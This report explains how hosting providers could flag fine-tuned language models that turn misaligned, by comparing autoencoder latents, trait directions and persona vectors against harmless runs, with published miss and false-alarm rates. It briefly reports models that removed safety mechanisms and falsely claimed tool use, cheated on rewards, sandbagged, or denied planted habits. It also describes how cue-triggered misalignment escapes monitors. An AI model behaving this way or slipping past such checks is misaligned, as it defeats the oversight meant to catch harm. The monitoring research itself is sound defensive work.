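1. Build an autoencoder for the base model and choose the latents to monitor.
2. Fix a set of texts, run the original model on them, and store each latent's average activation.
3. Train several copies of the model on harmless data and record how much each latent rises in each copy.
4. When a customer's run ends, run the tuned model on the same texts and average each latent again.
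5. Subtract the original model's averages and compare the differences with the rises in the harmless copies.
6. Release the model if every latent stays below its threshold. Otherwise, hold it back for more tests.

### The calculation

For a latent i in a model M, the average activation over P texts is

Aᵢ(M) = (1/P) Σₚ (1/Tₚ) Σₜ aᵢ(M, p, t)

where Tₚ is the number of tokens in text p and aᵢ(M, p, t) is the latent's activation at token t. Vetter and colleagues also average within each text before averaging across texts, which keeps one long text from dominating the result. The rise is

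Δᵢ = Aᵢ(tuned) − Aᵢ(original)

and the score that the provider compares with its threshold is

sᵢ = (Δᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ

where mᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the rise across the harmless runs. The score is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the customer's model exceeds a typical harmless run.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A provider uses three texts. In the original model, the toxic persona latent averages 0.10, 0 and 0.05 on them, and in the customer's model it averages 0.25, 0.08 and 0.12. The overall averages are 0.05 and 0.15, so the latent has risen by 0.10. The provider also monitors the sarcastic advice latent, and it has six harmless runs for comparison:

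| Run (invented) | Rise in toxic persona | Rise in sarcastic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice sorting | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Legal summaries | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Medical questions | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Python help | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Customer support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sarcastic chatbot | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| **New customer** | **0.10** | **0.20** |

For the toxic persona latent, the harmless runs have a mean rise of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the customer's model scores (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.02 = 3. The sarcastic advice latent rose twice as much in the customer's model, but its harmless runs have a mean rise of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.114, so the score is only 1.1. With a threshold of 2.5 for both latents, the provider would hold the model back because of the toxic persona latent.

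The sarcasm score depends almost entirely on one harmless run, the sarcastic chatbot. Without it, the mean would be 0.024 and the standard deviation 0.018, and the customer's model would score 9.7.

A score of 3 is also weak evidence of a problem when the provider has only six runs to compare against. If the rises follow a normal distribution and the provider knows their mean and standard deviation exactly, about 1 in 740 harmless runs will score 3 or more. If the provider has to estimate both, this rises to about 1 in 50 with six runs, or about 1 in 300 with 30 runs.

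### Choosing the harmless runs

A customer could realistically want a sarcastic chatbot. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* uses one, the factual but sarcastic "Clippy", to show how training data should be formatted. Clippy answers a question about the biggest ocean by naming the Pacific and adding, "It's not like it's a small pond or anything." Training on such answers could well raise the sarcasm latents without making the model harmful.

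But including runs that train sarcastic chatbots in a single pool of harmless runs would make the check less sensitive for every customer. Training a model to sort invoices should not make it sarcastic, so a rise of 0.20 should worry its provider. It would be better to compare each customer's run with harmless runs of a similar kind.

The closest comparison is a harmless run in the same subject, like the sound copies that Vetter and colleagues trained. For a supervised job, a provider could create a similar run by having the original model answer the customer's prompts, then training a second copy on those answers. This roughly doubles the cost of training, so it makes most sense for models that the ordinary check has already flagged.

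This second copy would be an imperfect control. A model changes little when it trains on its own answers, but a customer's good, human-written answers might change it a lot. The provider could then mistake a new writing style for a change in the model's character.

Results can also vary with the random seed used in training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Harmfulness scores differed between models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. That study graded answers instead of reading latents, but Arditi and Chen's repeated Qwen runs suggest that latents can vary in the same way. A provider should therefore train on each harmless dataset several times, with different seeds.

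The harmless runs should also use the same training method and cover the settings customers can choose. Microsoft uses LoRA, and Drake and Eberstadt found a case where LoRA and full fine-tuning moved a model's activations in opposite directions along a persona direction. Microsoft's customers can set the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. A model trained for ten passes will probably drift further from the original than one trained for one pass, even on the same harmless examples.

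### Choosing the texts

The provider can compare the features on questions that tend to bring out bad behaviour, on ordinary requests, or on samples of the customer's own data. Wang and colleagues' 44 test questions worked better than ordinary requests, often even when used one at a time. But someone has to write such questions with a particular kind of misbehaviour in mind.

The customer's data doesn't have this limitation. When Wang and colleagues ranked the latents on 100 random examples from each of nine harmful training sets instead of the test questions, the four main persona latents came close together:

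- #31 (sarcasm/satire) was 45th.
- #55 (sarcasm in fiction) was 47th.
- #10 (toxic persona) was 58th.
- #89 (sarcastic advice) was 73rd.

The other six latents linked to misalignment ranked much lower. The best of them, #269 (scathing review), was 316th, and two were not in the top 1,000. Latent #249 (understatement) came 322nd, though it might have ranked higher if the test had included subtly wrong advice, which tends to activate it.

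This is encouraging for a provider that wants to search for unknown problems, since a person could read descriptions of 100 latents. It is less informative about the check described above, which compares a fixed latent with a threshold. The test included no sound models, so it doesn't show how much the same latents rise on a customer's data after harmless training. The ranks are also averages over nine datasets, but a provider has only one dataset per customer.

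Customer data also makes the subtraction more important. A text full of sarcastic advice may activate latent #89 even in the original model, because the model is reading sarcasm, so only the difference between the two models shows what training changed. The provider has to run the original model again for each customer because it can't store the averages in advance.

The provider should run both models on the same text. If each model is run on its own answers, a latent may be more active in the tuned model only because that model's answers are malicious, which grading the answers would also reveal. The provider can also compare the latents on the question alone, before either model generates an answer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer uploads no full answers, so the provider could sample some from the tuned model and run both models on them.

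A provider should run its texts both with and without the customer's system message. The message influences the activations on every token after it, even if the provider leaves the message's own tokens out of the averages, as Wang and colleagues did. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message after training as during it, because the model may otherwise perform differently. Including the message would therefore bring the test closer to how the customer will use the model, and might expose some misalignment that appears only when the message is present.

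A provider would do best to measure the features separately on each set of texts, because averaging the results from 44 revealing questions with those from 1,000 ordinary requests would hide a rise that occurs only on the revealing questions.

### Choosing latents by activation or attribution

A provider can shorten the list with little computation by ranking latents by how much their activation rose. Vetter and colleagues found that only 7% to 27% of latents changed at all after fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. The latents related to misalignment were easiest to find in the middle layers. Early layers mostly reflected the prompt's structure, and late layers mostly reflected the output's structure.

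But the latents that rise most are often not the ones that cause bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore rank latents by attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. For a bad answer, they estimate how much the model's loss on that answer would increase if they replaced the activation along the latent's direction with its usual value. A large increase means the latent made the bad answer more probable.

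Calculating this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents. Attribution approximates all of them from one gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each activation changes:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, ā is the average list over many prompts, dᵢ is the latent's direction and gₜ is the gradient. The dot multiplies matching numbers in two lists and adds the results. The first bracket measures how much the loss would change if the direction became slightly more active, and the second measures how much more active it is than usual.

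In the earlier toy case, the tuned model's activations were (2, 0.6, 0.8) and the villainous speech direction was (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the usual activations are (2, 0, 0), the second bracket is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Suppose the first bracket is −0.5 for an answer that recommends robbing a bank. The attribution is then 0.5, so removing villainous speech from the activations would increase the loss by about 0.5 and cut the answer's probability by about 39%. If the first bracket is +0.3 for an answer that recommends freelance work, the attribution is −0.3, because villainous speech makes that answer less likely.

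Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the good answer's attribution from the bad one's, which gives 0.8 here. This removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as being lists of ways to earn money. They then average the difference over tokens and many pairs of answers. The approximation is poor if the gradient changes a lot between the usual and actual activations.

They compared the two ways of ranking in December 2025. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts from their health-advice model, and 148 pairs from the model that validated users' beliefs too readily. They steered with the top 100 latents from each ranking. For both models, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

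The comparison shows that attribution is better at finding the latents that cause bad answers, but a provider also needs latents that work as warning signs. A latent could contribute strongly to bad answers without being much more active than in the original model, and the check would miss it. The provider could use attribution to list candidates, then keep those whose activation rises in models it knows to be misaligned and stays low after harmless training.

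Attribution can't replace the check, because it needs examples of the bad behaviour, and the provider has none if a customer's model has given only harmless answers in testing. But if the provider flags a model and further tests produce bad answers, attribution could help explain them. It needs only the tuned model, not the original.

### Long and repeated training

The procedure is reliable only if an autoencoder built for the original model still describes the tuned one, which may not be true after long training. A provider could check this by measuring how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs each model's activations. If the error is much larger for the tuned model, a low reading on latent #10 is not good evidence that the misaligned persona is inactive, because the latent may no longer match the feature it used to represent.

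A provider could respond by training the autoencoder further on the tuned model's activations and seeing which latents change, a method Wang and colleagues credit to Bricken and colleagues. This would add a second training run to every job, and the readings might not be comparable between customers.

Customers can also tune a model more than once, so the provider should always compare the result with its own original model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide and Microsoft's both describe starting a new job from a model the customer has already tuned. If the provider compared each model only with the previous one, five runs that each raised latent #10 by 0.04 could all pass, though the total rise would be 0.20.

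### What it would cost

Most of the work comes before the first customer, when the provider has to train the autoencoder and run steering tests. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 latents at one steering strength and 40 of them at 15 strengths. With one answer to each of the 44 questions, those tests require generating and grading (1,000 + 40 × 15) × 44 = 70,400 answers.

The harmless runs would add to the cost, particularly for reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft automatically pauses a customer's reinforcement fine-tuning job when training and grading have cost $5,000. Thirty harmless runs that each reached that limit would cost $150,000 at customers' prices, though many could be smaller and the provider would pay less.

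The check takes little compute per job. Suppose every text has 300 tokens. Running the tuned model on 44 test questions takes 13,200 tokens, and running both the original and tuned models on 100 of the customer's examples takes another 60,000. One pass through a training set of 6,000 examples takes 1.8 million tokens, so the check would process about 4% as many. It also takes less compute per token, since the provider doesn't have to update any weights and can stop each run at the middle layer, where the autoencoder reads the activations. For a job with only 50 examples, the number OpenAI recommends starting with, the check could take more compute than the training.

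### What providers check now

OpenAI and Microsoft test both customers' data and the tuned models' answers. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks* guide. It first screens the training file automatically, then tests the trained model in 13 categories of harm, including illicit advice, hate, propaganda and encouragement of self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many examples fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

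These tests would probably catch a model that recommends robbing a bank. They seem less suited to the cheating version of GPT-4o, which removed safety mechanisms and claimed to have used tools it lacked. None of the 13 categories is specifically about deception, sabotage or insecure code.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar process for GPT-4-era models. Microsoft checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. If a job is paused, Microsoft runs a similar evaluation before the customer can deploy the latest checkpoint.

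A feature check would fit into this process just after the simulated conversations. Microsoft currently stores only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. To improve its thresholds over time, it would also need to store the latent readings and find out which of the models it released later caused trouble.

For reinforcement jobs, Microsoft also shows customers the average reward on the training prompts and on a separate set of validation prompts. It tells them that a large gap between the two may indicate reward hacking. The gap can expose a trick that works only on the training prompts. But if a trick fools the grader regardless of the prompt, both averages will rise and the run will look successful on the chart.

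Neither company's documentation of these checks mentions latents, activations or any other measurement of the model's internals. The feature comparisons in Anthropic's system cards cover only its own training, where it can choose suitable transcripts and have researchers study the features that changed. A hosting service would have to decide on every job automatically or almost automatically.

### Who can still tune a model

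OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages and will stop accepting all new jobs in January 2027. It stopped accepting jobs from organisations new to the service on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Reinforcement fine-tuning had an earlier end date because OpenAI offered it only for o4-mini, which was due to shut down in October.

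In April 2026, Microsoft expanded its reinforcement fine-tuning service by offering cheaper training for o4-mini from more than 13 regions and letting customers use GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026). In May, it made reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 generally available, though customers still need an invitation. Amazon also still offers reinforcement fine-tuning.

Microsoft also still fine-tunes GPT-4o for customers. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* extended the service for current customers. To monitor latent #10 in these runs, Microsoft would need to get OpenAI's autoencoder or build its own and search for the equivalent latents.

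Open-weight models would be the easiest to start with. Microsoft offers supervised fine-tuning for gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Ministral 3B. A provider can build an autoencoder for any of these without the model developer's help, and outside researchers could repeat the procedure on the same weights.

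## How often would such a check miss or wrongly flag a model?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published miss and false-alarm rates for misaligned-persona features on customers' fine-tuned models. Latent #10 perfectly separated misaligned from sound models in a set of 26 GPT-4o models, but the set was small and the models were similar. The best estimate comes from *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which tested a related check on four smaller open-weight models by tracking seven directions in their activations during training. On new datasets, the check missed 1.8% of misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of sound ones. It did much worse when the training differed from the runs used to set it up.

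### Seven directions instead of one latent

The directions stand for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system messages that call for it and five that call for the opposite. For example, one harmlessness message tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite tells it to help regardless of harm.

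They combined each message with 30 questions, such as whether to invest all one's savings in cryptocurrency, and recorded the activations at the last token before the model's answer. To get the trait's direction d, they subtracted the average for the opposite messages from the average for the trait messages and scaled the result to length 1. This requires only the original model, so a provider can find the directions without an autoencoder or a misaligned example.

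To measure a tuned model, the researchers ran it on 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations h at the same position. The reading for each trait is

(h_tuned − h_original) · d / |h_original|

In the earlier toy case, the activations went from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0.6, 0.8). If the harmlessness direction were the exact opposite of the villainous-speech direction, (0, −0.6, −0.8), the top of the fraction would be −1. The original activations have size 2, so the reading would be −0.5. Dividing by that size matters because the typical size of the activations differed by a factor of about 80 between models.

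Seven readings don't show how badly a model behaves, so the monitor must be calibrated on models whose behaviour is known. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes obeys harmful requests. They trained each combination three times with LoRA on 1,000 examples and examined 13 checkpoints per run.

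At every checkpoint, the model answered 72 questions from Betley's study and GPT-4o graded the answers. For each model, the researchers then fitted a random forest (which averages the estimates of many decision trees) to predict the misalignment score from the seven readings. They counted a checkpoint as misaligned if its actual score was above 6%, and the monitor flagged any checkpoint with a predicted score above 6%.

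### The test on 468 checkpoints

For the test, the researchers trained the same four models on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and lists of numbers with sinister associations. The 36 runs gave 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were misaligned. The monitor missed four of these and wrongly flagged five of the other 251. After allowing for the similarity between checkpoints from the same run, the 95% intervals are 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

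The researchers also tried other inputs:

| What the monitor reads | Missed | Wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the overall change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Autoencoder with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The check's error rate depends on which traits it uses. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of misaligned checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. A check using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same number of errors as one using all seven traits, but one using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 63 checkpoints, including every misaligned one from Llama.

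Keeping the readings separate also helps. A single axis, towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation between training runs, but a monitor that used only this axis had a miss rate of 18.9%. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far along it, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

The low error rates depend on using the random forest. With the same seven readings, gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, wrongly flagged 11.6% of sound checkpoints. Ridge regression, which adds the readings up with fixed weights, missed 16.6% of misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21.1% of sound ones. In cross-validation on the calibration data, the three methods had almost the same accuracy at the 6% threshold, and gradient boosting had the highest AUROC. A provider with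 only that data might well have chosen gradient boosting and had almost six times as many false alarms as with the random forest.

The sound checkpoints were also fairly easy to classify. No model trained on the number lists went above 6%, so those 12 runs supplied 156 of the 251 sound checkpoints, and most of those 156 had changed little internally. All five false alarms came from the other 95.

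### Persona vectors and the small autoencoder

The "evil" persona vector is the closest counterpart to latent #10 in this comparison, since both are single directions for a malicious character. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference in activations as the vector. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, and that steering with them controlled those shifts.

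Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the evil vector for each of their four models. The vector's AUROC of 0.939 supports the link between a model's movement along it and the model's later behaviour. But to catch nearly all the misaligned checkpoints, the monitor also had to flag a quarter of the aligned ones.

The comparison with the seven directions is uneven because the researchers used ridge regression for the persona vector, the method that had done best for it on the calibration data. With ridge regression, the seven directions missed far more than the persona vector. With a random forest, the persona vector missed 14.7% and wrongly flagged 8.4%. So the advantage comes from combining several readings with a flexible predictor. A provider could try the same with the ten GPT-4o latents instead of setting a threshold for latent #10 alone.

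The small autoencoder's result is weak evidence about the one built for GPT-4o, which has about 8,000 times as many latents and was trained on about 136 billion tokens. The small one was trained for a few seconds on a small sample. With only 256 latents to describe activations of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, it is unlikely to have one specifically for toxic characters.

The researchers also gave the predictor all 256 latents, without first using steering to find which ones affect behaviour. Each model had only 156 calibration checkpoints, so the predictor had more inputs than examples and could easily pick up accidental patterns. Even so, gradient boosting on the small autoencoder's latents reached an AUROC of 0.975, close to that of the seven directions. It ranked the checkpoints well but missed 41.9% of the misaligned ones, because the scores it predicted for them were below the 6% threshold.

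### Does the alarm come early?

The seven-direction monitor usually flagged a model only once its behaviour had changed. In the 24 test runs that became misaligned, the first flag came before the misalignment score passed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. Llama trained on risky financial advice had the longest mean lead, at ten steps.

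A check that gives no advance warning can still be useful if the provider has saved earlier checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, on average, 93% of the learning on the insecure-code task took place before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, they could stop at a checkpoint that was not yet misaligned and kept at least 90% of the task performance. A provider whose model is flagged could therefore often return to an earlier checkpoint and still give the customer most of the task performance they wanted.

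### Harmless training that changes the model a lot

A monitor might detect any change in a model, not just misalignment. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues took stories that encourage reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each of the same prompts. They trained all four models three times on each version.

On average, the models trained on reckless answers gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, and those trained on safe answers did so at most 0.5% of the time. Training on safe answers still moved Llama's seven readings 72% as far as training on reckless answers did, and Qwen's 65% as far.

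Without recalibration, the monitor wrongly flagged two of 216 sound checkpoints (0.9%), so it was detecting more than how much a model had changed. It missed six of 96 misaligned checkpoints (6.2%), all with misalignment scores between 6% and 8.4%. Four of the six were among Qwen's eight misaligned checkpoints. Two of the three finished Qwen models trained on reckless answers were above the 6% threshold for misalignment, but the monitor flagged only one of the three.

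This control is much closer to a provider's problem than a comparison with school mathematics would be. But none of the study's harmless datasets is meant to train a sarcastic chatbot or a game villain.

### When the calibration no longer fits

The error rates changed sharply when the researchers used the monitor outside the conditions of its calibration:

| Change | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
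| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B instead of the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B instead of the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Training that starts from a misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

With LoRA, the readings built up over about 60 steps, but with full fine-tuning they levelled off within ten. The readings still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.93), so the threshold was the main problem. A lower threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers could find it only because they already knew which fully fine-tuned models were misaligned.

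Fitting a new predictor to Qwen 14B's own calibration runs reduced its miss rate from 100% to 16.4%. Errors on models that were already misaligned before tuning were harder to fix. Even after recalibration, the monitor flagged every sound checkpoint when the cut-off for misalignment was 5% or 10%, probably because it measures change and a model that starts out misaligned has less far to move. This is another reason to compare repeatedly tuned models with the provider's original.

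Long training caused false alarms. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 harmless instructions for 626 steps and added the step number to the seven readings. One version of this monitor flagged 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints, even though its calibration included another long, harmless run. A simpler version, using the main axis and the step number, made no errors on three of the four models and wrongly flagged 2.8% of Gemma's harmless checkpoints. But its accuracy was sensitive to the threshold. Lowering the probability needed for a flag from 0.5 to 0.4 made it flag 25% of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and raising it to 0.6 made it miss 26% of Llama's misaligned ones.

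The calibration data matters just as much. Two of the three test datasets consist of bad advice, and so does one of the calibration datasets. When the researchers removed all the advice data from an expanded calibration set, the monitor missed only 7.6% of the misaligned advice-trained checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%, including every misaligned checkpoint from Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

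This failure was inevitable for Qwen and Gemma, because a random forest's estimate is an average of scores from its calibration data and can't exceed the highest of them. Without the advice and sports data, neither model had a calibration checkpoint above 6%, so the monitor could never predict a score high enough to flag a checkpoint. A provider that uses this method therefore has to train some misaligned models deliberately. The comparison with harmless runs described in the previous section doesn't require this, but no one has measured its error rates.

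### What the rates would mean for 10,000 jobs

Most customers presumably upload harmless data, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than catches. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 50 of them produce misaligned models. The 0.5% is an assumption, since no one has published the real share. At the error rates of the seven-direction monitor, the provider would get

50 × (1 − 0.018) ≈ 49 catches and 9,950 × 0.020 = 199 false alarms.

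About one flagged model in five would be misaligned. At the persona vector's rates, the provider would catch about 48 misaligned models and wrongly flag 2,537 others, so only one in every 54 flagged models would be misaligned. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of misaligned models. If 500 of the 10,000 models were misaligned, the seven-direction monitor would catch 491 and wrongly flag 190 others, so 72% of its flags would be correct.

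These are rates per checkpoint, but a provider needs rates per job. If it examined 13 checkpoints of each run and the errors were independent, then at a 2.0% false-alarm rate it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23% of sound jobs, or about 2,300 customers. The errors in the study were not independent. All five false alarms came from runs that later became misaligned, so the monitor flagged none of the 12 runs that stayed sound. It flagged at least once each of the 24 runs that became misaligned.

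The check classified every run correctly, but it was tested on very few runs. Even if those runs were a random sample of customers' jobs, zero false alarms in 12 sound runs would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 22%, and zero misses in 24 misaligned runs with a miss rate as high as 12%. Among 9,950 sound jobs, there could therefore be anywhere from almost no false alarms to about 2,200.

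A false alarm does less harm if it only triggers more tests. The seven-direction monitor would flag 248 of the 10,000 models. Sampling 3,000 answers from each flagged model would require 744,000 answers, compared with 30 million for all 10,000 models. Sampling the models flagged by the persona vector would require about 7.8 million.

A provider could also skip the monitor and ask every finished model the 72 questions, which would take 720,000 answers. That test makes no errors in this study because its results define which checkpoints count as misaligned. The monitor saves the most work when a provider wants to check many checkpoints of each run, since it needs no generated answers or grading. The monitor might also detect faults that 72 answers would not reveal, but the study can't show this.

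### Models with the same score can behave differently

These error rates depend on rough labels. With 72 graded answers, four misaligned ones give a score of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can determine whether a checkpoint counts as misaligned. A model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time will give at least five among 72 answers in about 29% of tests. Some of the monitor's errors near the threshold may therefore be labeling errors, and some of its correct results may be luck. The choice of grader seems less important. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 36 finished models kept the same label.

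A single score also doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour a model has learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures eight kinds separately: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour.

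The researchers trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on good answers to the same prompts. They compared each tuned model with its original and left out test items on the subject it was trained on, so a model trained on insecure code was not scored on writing malware. Models with nearly the same score on Betley's eight questions had very different profiles across the eight behaviours.

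This weakens any monitor calibrated on a single score. Suppose one model deceives users in 20% of its answers and another discriminates in 20%. The predictor is trained to give both the same output, although their own training may have shifted the two models along different directions. If the calibration data contains only deceptive models, the predictor could give the discriminating model a low score.

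Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with a second test of 140 prompts covering all seven traits. The monitor's decisions agreed with that test for 96.4% of checkpoints, but it missed 20.9% of the Qwen checkpoints that had clearly deteriorated on the second test. The second test also averages all its results into one score. A provider could instead calibrate a separate predictor for each behaviour that EMERGE measures. This would take much more work, since EMERGE uses ten answers to each open-ended prompt and each behaviour would need its own misaligned examples.

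### Other tools a provider could use

The simplest alternative is to grade the model's answers, as OpenAI and Microsoft already do, and this is also the easiest to explain to a customer whose model is blocked. The other options look for differences between models that nobody has written a test for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compare two of these, one using autoencoders and the other using language models to describe how two models' behaviour differs. They note that researchers had no established criteria for judging such methods, so the published figures for different tools are hard to compare.

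A provider could avoid building an autoencoder by reading single neurons, which are the model's own units. Like a latent, each neuron has a fixed direction, which it adds to the residual stream when active. Earlier researchers mostly considered neurons too hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026) dispute this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

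Researchers chose neurons in open-weight models based on the text that activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones. Neurons are therefore a low-compute starting point for a model that has no autoencoder. However, these results don't give a miss rate for customer-tuned models, because detecting harmful text is a different task from flagging a harmful model.

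A third option is to have the tuned model describe how it has changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks or making mistakes only when correcting spelling. They then trained an adapter, a single small set of added weights that makes each copy state its habit when asked. A provider can attach the same adapter to a customer's model and ask what is unusual about it, and the answer could be much more informative than a rise in latent #10.

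The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a bad habit and have learned to deny it. Given ten guesses, an automated investigator using the adapter named the habit 59% of the time. The rate was 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. These models were harder to check than most customers' models would be, but a 41% miss rate is too high for a provider to rely on the adapter alone.

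False reports are also a problem. When the researchers asked about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), the adapter reported it in 33.0% of answers from two models that did sandbag and in 15.8% of answers from models that did not. These rates are per answer, and the models in the second group had other unwanted behaviors, so the false-alarm rate for sound customer models is unknown.

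An adapter trained on planted habits may also miss side effects that nobody intended. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, therefore collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They used 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories to measure how fine-tuning had changed each model's compliance with harmful requests, and trained an adapter to describe the change. The adapter worked to some extent on models and categories it had not seen, and worked better when it processed the change from fine-tuning separately from the original model's activations.

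Their target is narrower than emergent misalignment, because a model can become more willing to help with a harmful request without becoming malicious. But other people had made these models for their own purposes, so the collection is closer to real customer jobs than anything in the trait-space study. A provider could measure persona features on such models to learn how often those features rise after ordinary training.

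## What could escape the comparison, by accident or by design?

A model with conditional misalignment could pass a comparison that uses only general questions, even if the customer meant no harm. Dubiński and colleagues produced such models with three methods that are supposed to make models safer: diluting bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected.

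### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to Betley's usual questions and did as well as ordinary GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. One of Betley's questions comes from a user who is bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

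For models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system message telling the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. For inoculated models, it was the instruction used in training:

| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Same questions with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
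| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, inoculated, wrong trivia answers from another model | Near 0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, inoculated, its own wrong trivia answers | Near 0% | 11.6% |

Dilution is the most worrying case for a provider because customers' data is often a mixture. Later training on good data worked much better than dilution, and the remaining misalignment was rare even with the cue.

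Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training can reduce the loss by changing how the model behaves either everywhere or only when a cue is present. If all the bad examples are code and all the good ones are chat, a general change would make the chat examples harder to fit, whereas a change tied to code would let the model fit both.

The last row is the closest to reinforcement fine-tuning, which also trains a model on its own answers. The researchers ran no reinforcement learning themselves, but they point to the models that learned to cheat in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study at Anthropic. After safety training on chat-like prompts, those models behaved well in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

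### Would activations on general questions still show it?

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B to be malicious only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then measured the model's activations along an "evil" persona vector. The readings stayed near the baseline without the trigger but rose sharply with it, so this model would probably have passed a comparison on general questions.

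This was a harder test than most customers' data would pose, because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to be malicious only when the trigger was present. They also took the activations from the model's own answers, which were harmless without the trigger, so the low reading partly repeats what a grader would have found. Running the original and tuned models on the same fixed text might reveal more.

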